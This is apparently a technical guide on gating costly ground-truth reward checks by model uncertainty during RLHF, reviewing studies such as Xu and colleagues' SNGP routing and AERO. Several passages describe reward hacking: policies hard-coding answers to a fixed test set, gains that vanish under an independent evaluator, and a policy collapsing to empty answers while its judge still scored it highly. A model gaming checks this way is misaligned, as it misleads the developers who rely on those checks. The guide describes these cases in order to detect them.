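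Lindner and colleagues choose queries by their effect on the final policy. Their method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then picks the query that reveals the most about that difference. In their food-gathering example, suppose the four ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. The two candidate routes differ only in whether they collect the apple or the corn, so the difference between their total rewards has a variance of 2. Rating the apple reduces that variance to 1, but rating the cherry doesn't change it.

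By the same reasoning, a gate should favor checks that resolve an error shared by many outputs. Suppose ten outputs use the same doubtful method, and each output's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 that comes entirely from uncertainty about the method. Checking one of them could remove a total variance of 2.5 across the ten scores, if the result settles whether the method works and the reward model learns from it. Checking an unrelated output whose score has a standard deviation of 1 could remove a variance of only 1. Applying the same dropout masks to all outputs can reveal such groups, because the scores of related outputs rise and fall together from one mask to the next.

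### Checks wasted on noisy labels

Aleatoric uncertainty leads to a different kind of waste. Let $v_e$ be the variance from the reward model's lack of knowledge and $v_a$ the variance of the noise in one human rating. Under a normal approximation, one rating reduces the first variance by

$$\frac{v_e^2}{v_e+v_a}.$$

If $v_e=1$ and $v_a=0.25$, a rating reduces the reward model's uncertainty by 0.8. If the values are reversed, a rating reduces it by only 0.05. The total variance is 1.25 in both cases, so a gate based on total uncertainty treats the two outputs alike, even though rating the first reduces the model's uncertainty 16 times as much.

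Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, used a dropout gate based on total uncertainty. Their gate decided when an agent should get help choosing an action from a language model. Let $p_t$ be the predicted probabilities in dropout pass $t$ and $\bar p$ their average. With $H$ as the entropy, they computed

$$U_e=\frac1T\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad U_a=\frac1T\sum_t H(p_t).$$

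The first part is epistemic and equals the information gain described earlier, and the second is aleatoric. Dropout separates the two, and adding them loses that distinction. For example, the total is 1 bit if every pass gives an answer a 50% chance of being correct, and it is also 1 bit if half the passes give 95% and half give 5%. The passes differ only in the second case. A gate for reward checks should generally use the epistemic part, $U_e$, alone.

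Even that separation depends on how well dropout represents epistemic uncertainty, so the developer should also measure the noise in the labels. For example, two people can independently rate 50 outputs that the gate sent for checking. Half the average squared difference between their ratings estimates $v_a$. If the reward model's average squared error against a single rating is barely larger than $v_a$, the model already predicts the average rating well and more checks will add little. Another sign that more checks will add little is that the same kinds of prompt keep triggering them after several retrainings.

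For prompts on which raters disagree, the developer can stop the checks or train the reward model on the share of raters who approve. Collecting several ratings per output also reduces the noise, but it multiplies the cost of each check. These measures are unnecessary when the ground-truth check is a deterministic proof checker.

### When the check gives a worse answer

A check improves the reward only if the evaluator is more accurate than the reward model on the outputs that the gate selects. Suppose the reward model is wrong about 30 of 100 selected outputs. An AI judge that is wrong about only 5% of all outputs could still be wrong about 35 of these 100, because they are probably harder than average. Using the judge would then increase the number of errors from 30 to 35.

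Monteiro and colleagues show how much the helper's quality matters. They trained agents to cross a grid representing a frozen lake with holes, then tested them on new maps. At each step, they measured the agent's uncertainty with 100 dropout passes. If the total uncertainty exceeded a threshold, a language model acted as the helper and chose the next move. This gate controlled actions after training rather than rewards during it, but few other experiments combine a dropout gate with a more expensive fallback.

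On new 8×8 maps, the agent's average reward was 0.79 without help and 0.71 with help from a 3-billion-parameter model. Most other models, including the largest (72 billion parameters), left the result unchanged. The standard deviations were above 0.4 over 100 episodes, so the lower reward could be due to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model also lengthened the average episode from 12.5 to 18.1 moves, which is harder to explain by chance. The researchers had tuned the thresholds separately, and they report that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters needed high thresholds to suppress unreliable advice. A threshold chosen for one evaluator may therefore be wrong for another.

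Help from larger models improved the performance of agents trained on 8×8 maps when they had to cross smaller ones. On 4×4 maps, the average reward was 0.95 with help from models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, but zero with the 3-billion-parameter model or no help. The gate triggered at every step in these tests, so the improvement came from the larger models' ability, not from selective use of them. Similarly, a trigger rate near 100% during reinforcement learning would mean the reward model was contributing almost nothing.

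Wrong checks also do lasting damage during reinforcement learning because their results become training labels. Suppose a judge wrongly approves an uncertain output. The policy gets a high reward for it, and retraining on that label leads the reward model to score similar outputs highly. If the variance of those scores then falls, the gate stops sending similar outputs to the judge, even though their scores are wrong.

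### Biased judges and incomplete tests

Agreement with a biased judge can look like progress. Oh and colleagues trained policies on preferences from several judges, including DeBERTa, a small model they chose as a deliberately weak judge. Policies often reached win rates above 90% according to DeBERTa while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. The benchmarks measured general ability, while the judge was supposed to reward harmlessness, so some of the decline could have been a real trade-off between the two. But a drop that large alongside such a high win rate is a clear reason to read the outputs.

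A stronger evaluator may not be independent of the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences. The PaLM 2 evaluation revealed more reward hacking. A developer who uses an AI judge as the fallback should therefore choose one trained on different data, and should compare its ratings with human ratings on the outputs the gate selects.

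Automatic tests have a similar weakness when they cover only part of the task. Suppose the ground-truth check consists of 20 tests, and a program contains hard-coded answers to them. The first such program may look unusual enough to trigger the gate, but it passes every test and gets the full reward. After retraining, the reward model may give similar programs high scores with low variance. Random audits that use the same 20 tests would find no errors.

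One remedy is to keep some tests out of both the reward and the training labels. If the share of programs that pass the 15 tests used for the reward rises from 60% to 90%, while the share that pass five hidden tests stays near 60%, the policy is probably exploiting gaps in the 15 tests. The hidden tests should be about as difficult as the others, so that the two pass rates start out similar.

Checks can also reject correct outputs, as happened when some valid proofs exceeded Lean's time limit. To find both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the developer can send a random sample of *checked* outputs to a more reliable evaluator, such as an expert who reads the program or a proof checker with a much longer time limit. Five second checks per step give 300 results in 60 steps, enough to tell whether the check's error rate is closer to 1% or 10%. The developer should sample both accepted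 and rejected outputs and calculate a separate error rate for each.

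## Judging whether the gate earned its cost

A gate that avoids all these failures may still not be worth running, because random checks might have produced an equally good policy. To find out, a developer needs four kinds of training run that differ only in how they get their rewards.

| Run | Source of rewards | What the comparison with the gated run shows |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | Reward model only | Whether the checks improved the policy |
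| Random checks | Ground-truth checks on randomly chosen outputs, at the same total cost | Whether uncertainty chose better than chance |
| Gated checks | Ground-truth checks on the most uncertain outputs | – |
| All checked | Ground-truth checks on every output | How much quality the gate gave up |

All runs should start from the same policy and reward model and use the same prompts. If the gated run retrains its reward model on the results of its ground-truth checks, the random run should do the same with its own results.

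Developers are most tempted to skip the random run, but without it, a selection rule that does worse than random can look like a success. Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model for harmlessness, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The trained policy beat its starting point in 66.4% of comparisons when their active rule chose which pairs to label, and in 85.1% when the pairs were chosen at random.

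### What equal cost means

The random run doesn't pay for dropout passes, so it can afford more checks. Let $f$ be the gate's trigger rate, $d$ the cost of the extra dropout passes for one output, and $c$ the cost of one check. The gated run spends $d+fc$ per output, and for the same money the random run can check a share

$$f+\frac{d}{c}.$$

If the gate triggers a check on 10% of outputs and the dropout passes take 0.2 seconds per output, the random run can check 10.3% of outputs in the same total time when a check takes 60 seconds, and 30% when it takes one second. With one-second checks, checking the 10% selected by the gate therefore has to help as much as checking a random 30%.

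Comparing a gated run with the all-checked run after the same number of updates shows how much quality the gate lost, while comparing them after the same spending shows whether the gated run's extra updates made up for that loss. The gated run that used repeated votes did well on the second comparison.

### An evaluator that took no part in training

The final grades should come from an evaluator that supplied neither rewards nor labels. In an extreme example of what can happen otherwise, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on preferences from Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety. The policy's average answer shrank from 206 characters to four by step 300, and from step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver-7B still scored the policy above its starting point more than 70% of the time.

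For proofs or programs, the final evaluator can be a checker with a much longer time limit or a set of hidden tests. For open-ended answers, it should be human raters or a judge from a different model family.

### How many runs

Two training runs with identical settings but different random seeds end up with different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods takes about

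$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each method. The second form assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the number of runs needed per method as 16 to detect a gain of 5 percentage points and about 99 to detect a gain of 2. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives similar numbers for fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, with about 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. Both sets imply a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. In the fine-tuning study, changing the seed moved the score more than any change to the data or the training recipe did.

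Other setups are much less noisy, so it makes sense to first estimate $\sigma$ from a few repeated runs. Grading the same policy several times doesn't help, because it measures only grading noise.

The results of individual runs matter as well as the average, which alone would hide collapses in some runs. With random selection and Beaver-7B as the judge, Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Oh and colleagues attribute that spread to collapses in individual runs.

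### What to report

A reader can judge a gated run only if its developer reports:

- the number of ground-truth checks, split into triggered checks and random audits
- total elapsed time, including time spent waiting for checks
- the cost of the dropout passes, with the number of passes and the dropout rate
- the number of seeds and the result of each
- the trigger rate over time, with the threshold and every retraining marked
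- the error rate in random audits over time, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections counted separately.

The dropout passes are easy to leave out of the comparison because no one is billed for them. For example, if checking every output would have taken only a fifth of training time and the dropout passes lengthen the run by 15%, they cancel much of the time saved by skipping checks.

No published study reports all of this for a dropout gate. The two that come closest used other uncertainty estimates, and both included random selection.

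### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues started their pairwise reward model, described earlier, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons in the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. They showed it every pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favor a response because of its position.

The SNGP passes the network's final representation $h$ of the pair through 4,096 random features, and a linear layer turns these into a raw score:

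$$g=\phi(h)^\top\beta,\qquad \phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{4096}}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The random values $W$ and $b$ stay fixed, and training sets $\beta$ and the rest of the network. After two passes through the data, a third pass with frozen weights computes how well the training comparisons cover each direction of the features:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=0.001\,I+\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad u=\sqrt{1+10\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}.$$

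Here $q_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response in training pair $i$ is better. A pair predicted to be even adds a weight of 0.25 to the sum, and one predicted with 98% confidence adds 0.02. If the features and predictions stay the same, adding a comparison cannot raise $u$, but dropout variance at a fixed dropout rate has no such guarantee. If $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ is 0.05, $u$ is 1.22, and if it is 0.10, $u$ is 1.41.

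The reward difference used in training is

$$\tilde p=\begin{cases} g/u & \text{if } u\le\bar u\\ J & \text{if } u>\bar u,\end{cases}$$

where $\bar u$ is the threshold and $J$ is the verdict of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that acts as the judge. $J$ is 2 if the first response is better, −2 if it is worse and 0 for a tie. Dividing $g$ by $u$ never changes the predicted winner, but it gives doubtful pairs slightly less influence even when nobody checks them.

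The SNGP alone lowered accuracy only slightly. On RM-Bench, a test with 11,943 comparisons in which a response's style can mislead a reward model, the SNGP version scored 68.0% and an ordinary version 68.7%. The next table shows the RM-Bench results as more pairs went to the judge.

| Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, most uncertain | Accuracy, random | Time, most uncertain | Time, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
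| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 632 s | 625 s |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

Selecting pairs at random improves accuracy roughly in proportion to the share sent. Selecting them by uncertainty achieved 69% of the improvement from sending every pair while sending only 44.1% of them, which is about 1.6 times the gain per call of random selection.

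With 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, each call added 19% more time for uncertain pairs than for random ones, presumably because harder cases led to longer reasoning. Random selection could have sent more pairs in the 3,007 seconds that the uncertainty rule needed, reaching about 78.5% by linear interpolation. The uncertainty rule's advantage is therefore 3.4 points at equal time, instead of 4.8.

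These gains came from an uncertainty estimate that ranks errors only moderately well. The Xu and colleagues poster gives rank correlations between uncertainty and accuracy of −0.23 on RM-Bench and −0.21 on RewardBench, an easier test. For a correlation of size $\rho$ and an error rate of $e$,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.5+\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{12\,e(1-e)}},$$

which gives about 0.64 and 0.68. A mediocre ranking can evidently be useful when the reward model is wrong on a third of the pairs and the judge is far better.

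A simpler rule might have done as well, though. Accuracy improved most in math (from 59.5% to 83.5%) and code (from 54.2% to 78.3%), where the reward model was weakest and the judge was strong. On safety questions it rose only from 91.2% to 92.7%. Sending all the math and code pairs and no others to the judge would have given an average of about 85%, perhaps with more calls. Xu and colleagues didn't compare their gate with a rule based on topic, or with one that sends the pairs whose predicted difference is closest to zero.

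The judge is also not ground truth, since it was wrong on 12% of RM-Bench pairs and 21% of the hardest ones. On RewardBench's chat questions, the judge alone scored 95.5%, while sending 42.5% of all pairs to the judge and using the reward model for the rest scored 98.3%. Checking every pair therefore doesn't necessarily give the best result.

### Did the trained policies improve?

For the training runs, Xu and colleagues used RLOO on 19,456 prompts with four responses each, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives win rates on two tests of open-ended answers, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length), and a ten-point rating from MT-Bench. GPT-4 models graded the answers, so the grader differed from the judge used in training.

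| Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Random 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

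The largest gated run scored 1.3 points higher on Arena-Hard than its random counterpart and 1.7 points higher than the run without a judge. Each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points, which covers only grading noise. Xu and colleagues report one policy per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different seed.

The policy trained with a random 6.4% of pairs sent to the judge scored 1.6 points lower on Arena-Hard than the one trained without the judge, though adding a more accurate judge should not hurt. Either chance can move a score by that much, or mixing the judge's fixed values of ±2 with the reward model's own scale lowers the score. Either way, the gate's 1.3-point advantage is hard to interpret.

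Uncertainty beat random selection at all three thresholds on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks used the same policies, though, so this amounts to three wins out of three, which would happen by luck one time in eight. There is good evidence that uncertainty finds the reward model's errors, but weak evidence that this produces a better policy.

Xu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the judge deciding every pair, so we don't know how much improvement was available. They didn't feed the judge's verdicts back into the reward model either, though they call this a natural extension, so the study provides no evidence on whether the trigger rate would then fall.

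The paper mentions MC dropout as an alternative to SNGP, but neither the main text nor the appendix tests it. According to the poster, Xu and colleagues chose SNGP because it needs one pass per pair, while dropout needs several. Their released code does include an MC dropout setting that works with the same threshold and random baseline, so someone could run the missing comparison with little new programming.

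### Choosing which prompts get a real label

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, retrained the reward model throughout the run. Their method trains a policy with online DPO, which repeatedly generates responses, labels a preferred and a rejected one for each prompt, and updates the policy on those pairs. The expensive evaluator, which they call the oracle, was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model playing the part of human labelers. Each round has five steps:

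1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small reward heads on a shared encoder each vote for the best response to each prompt.
3. Prompts on which the heads disagree most go to the oracle. For these, one randomly chosen head picks the first response. The second is the response whose difference in reward from the first varies most across the heads. The oracle then labels the pair.
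4. For every other prompt, the method takes the pair about which the heads are most confident on average and uses their prediction as a synthetic label.
5. The policy trains on both kinds of label, and the heads train only on the oracle's.

The last rule stops the heads from learning their own mistakes. The oracle provides all labels for the first eight rounds, because untrained heads' votes aren't useful.

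Disagreement is the entropy of the votes,

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j\log\hat p_j,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the share of heads that vote for response $j$. It is 0 if all 20 heads agree, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses. If two responses are almost equally good, the heads may split even though choosing the wrong one would do no harm.

The threshold comes from Otsu's method, originally used to separate the dark and light parts of an image. It sorts the batch's scores and splits them where $w_0w_1(m_0-m_1)^2$ is largest, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of prompts in the two groups and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average scores. For six prompts with entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, the split falls after the third. The threshold doesn't depend on the price of an oracle label, so the number of requests is the same whether a label costs a cent or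 a hundred dollars.

To avoid using labels on ambiguous pairs, the method also discards any pair for which the average entropy of the heads' individual predictions is above 0.6. A single head exceeds that limit when it gives either response between a 29% and a 71% chance of being preferred. Singhal and colleagues treat this entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. But in their experiments the oracle always gave the same label to the same pair, so the labels contained no noise, and the filter just removed pairs that the heads predicted to be close. It discarded many pairs right after the eight opening rounds, when the heads had been trained on few labels, and only 5 to 10 per round from about round 30. Too little training would explain that pattern at least as well as ambiguous pairs would. Turning the filter off made only a small difference.

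### AERO's results

The table shows the number of oracle labels (in thousands) and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score at the end of training. COPO gives the policy a bonus for novel responses. SEA uses the same 20 heads to pick pairs but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B: labels | Score | Llama 1B: labels | Score | Llama 8B: labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
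| Before training | – | 10.14 | – | 8.06 | – | 29.71 |
| Online DPO | 64.0 | 12.85 | 64.0 | 8.81 | 38.4 | 40.47 |
| COPO | 64.0 | 12.50 | 64.0 | 11.09 | 38.4 | 38.85 |
| SEA | 45.3 | 14.23 | 45.3 | 11.54 | 27.3 | 44.36 |
| AERO | 31.5 | 15.32 | 27.3 | 11.71 | 18.3 | 44.39 |

AERO matched or beat SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels. The scores for COPO, SEA and AERO on the two small models are averages over three seeds, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.5. The lead on Qwen is about 2.5 standard errors, but the other two leads are far too small to distinguish from noise. These standard errors imply a $\sigma$ of roughly 0.4 to 0.9 points, much lower than the 5 points in the studies above. Two of Xu and colleagues' three AlpacaEval differences are half a point, and detecting a difference of that size would still take about 31 runs per method at a $\sigma$ of 0.7.

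The most relevant test for a gate replaced AERO's disagreement signal with random choice and kept the average share of oracle labels the same. On the Llama 1B model, AERO had the higher average win rate at every label budget, and it did better over the whole run for all three seeds. Choosing by disagreement was therefore probably better than choosing at random here, although if the two were equally good, AERO would still win on all three seeds one time in eight.

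This table shows win rates from a sweep over fixed shares, with the oracle grading each policy against the starting policy.

| Share of prompts sent to the oracle | Oracle labels | Win rate after 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| AERO's threshold (about 46%) | 26,900–27,600 | 63.8–64.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

Each fixed share had only one run, so the small differences mean little. But quadrupling the number of labels had almost no visible effect, and AERO's automatic threshold requested more than twice as many labels as needed. No run stopped using the oracle after the first eight rounds, so it is unclear whether 15% is close to the minimum or whether even those labels were mostly unnecessary. The same question remains for the run gated by repeated votes.

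AERO needed fewer labels than online DPO but more computation. Over three seeds, AERO took about 160 GPU-hours and 81,800 oracle labels, while online DPO took about 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 labels. AERO therefore used roughly three extra GPU-seconds for every label it avoided, mostly because it generated 20 responses per prompt instead of two. That is well worth it if a person provides the labels, but the oracle in this experiment was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that can probably score a pair in less than three GPU-seconds. Still, after about 12 GPU-hours per seed, AERO's policies became better than online DPO's for the same computation.

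### How AERO changed over training

The share of prompts sent to the oracle barely changed. Based on the label counts for Llama 1B, it was about 44% between rounds 100 and 300 and 41% between rounds 300 and 500. The heads could have learned without changing this share, because Otsu's method compares the prompts in a batch with each other. If every vote entropy halved, the split would stay the same. Average vote entropy is more informative, but it didn't fall either. It was 0.44 early in training, 0.51 in the middle and 0.49 at the end. The policy was also changing, and the method deliberately keeps the heads different by tying each to its own starting weights, so a steady value may mean that the heads' learning kept pace with the changes in the policy.

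Singhal and colleagues also audited the synthetic labels, which few studies do. In a separate run of 100 rounds, they queried the oracle on all 6,381 pairs that the heads had labeled after the opening rounds. The heads' labels matched the oracle's on 76.4% of pairs, so nearly a quarter were wrong by the oracle's standard, even though the method had picked prompts with little disagreement and the most confident pair for each. The policy improved despite these errors. The audit covered only the first fifth of a normal run, so it can't show whether such errors became more common later, as confident errors tend to.

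Whether training the 8B model seemed worth the money depended on the choice of final test. The model's AlpacaEval score rose from 29.7 to 44.4. But on Arena-Hard, after adjusting for length and formatting, AERO's policy scored 17.2% and the untrained policy 17.0%, with intervals of more than a point on either side.

### A matching test of MC dropout

| | SNGP routing | AERO |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate selects | Pairs of responses | Prompts |
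| Source of uncertainty | Distance from the training comparisons | Votes of 20 heads |
| Expensive evaluator | DeepSeek-R1 | An 8B reward model |
| Share sent during training | 7% to 18% | About 46% |
| Reward model retrained | No | Every round |
| Random selection at the same rate | One policy per setting | Three seeds |
| Audit of unchecked labels during training | None | 76.4% correct, early rounds only |

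Together, the two studies make it plausible that a gate can modestly outperform random checks. Their results don't necessarily hold for dropout, which often ranked errors less well than the other methods in the comparisons described earlier.

The first stage of a dropout test needs no policy training. A developer would train Xu and colleagues' reward model with dropout on the same comparisons, then collect DeepSeek-R1's verdict on every RM-Bench pair once. Any gate can then be tested on the stored verdicts without calling DeepSeek-R1 again. The test should compare dropout, the SNGP, random choice, the smallest predicted difference and a rule based on topic, with each selecting the same shares of pairs for checking. If dropout does no better than the smallest predicted difference, which takes one ordinary pass, there is no reason to continue to the next stage.

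The second stage is a set of training runs with a ground-truth check, such as a proof checker, and a reward model that learns from the results. A fixed threshold, normalized by the spread of the scores, would make the trigger rate meaningful. The compute needed depends on the type of reward model. For four responses to a prompt, a model that reads pairs in both orders needs 12 passes, or 48 with four dropout masks, while one that scores each response separately needs 16 with four masks.

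A version based on AERO would replace the 20 heads with 20 masks on a single head, which adds almost no computation. But because the masks share one set of weights, the developer should first confirm that prompts with split votes have wrong labels more often.

The comparison has five kinds of run: checks chosen by dropout, checks chosen by another estimator, random checks, no checks, and checks on every output. If pilot runs give a $\sigma$ of 1 point and the smallest difference worth detecting is 2 points, four seeds of each kind are enough, for a total of 20 runs. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, each kind needs about 99 seeds, and the developer would do better to test on a smaller task.

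### A checklist for a gated run

1. Does the gated policy beat the policy trained without checks, according to an evaluator that took no part in training? If not, the checks added nothing, and the developer can drop them.
2. Does it beat random checks at the same total cost, with the dropout passes included? If not, keep the checks and choose them at random.
3. Is it close enough to the policy trained with every output checked, or cheaper for the same quality? If neither, check everything.
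4. Are the differences in the first three answers larger than seeds alone would produce, and did every seed finish without a collapse? If not, treat the result as undecided and run more seeds.
5. Did the audited error rate among unchecked outputs stay steady until the end, for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections? If it rose, reject the final policy and go back to an earlier one.
6. Can the developer explain each lasting change in the trigger rate by the policy, the retraining or the threshold? If not, don't cite a falling rate as evidence that the reward model has learned.
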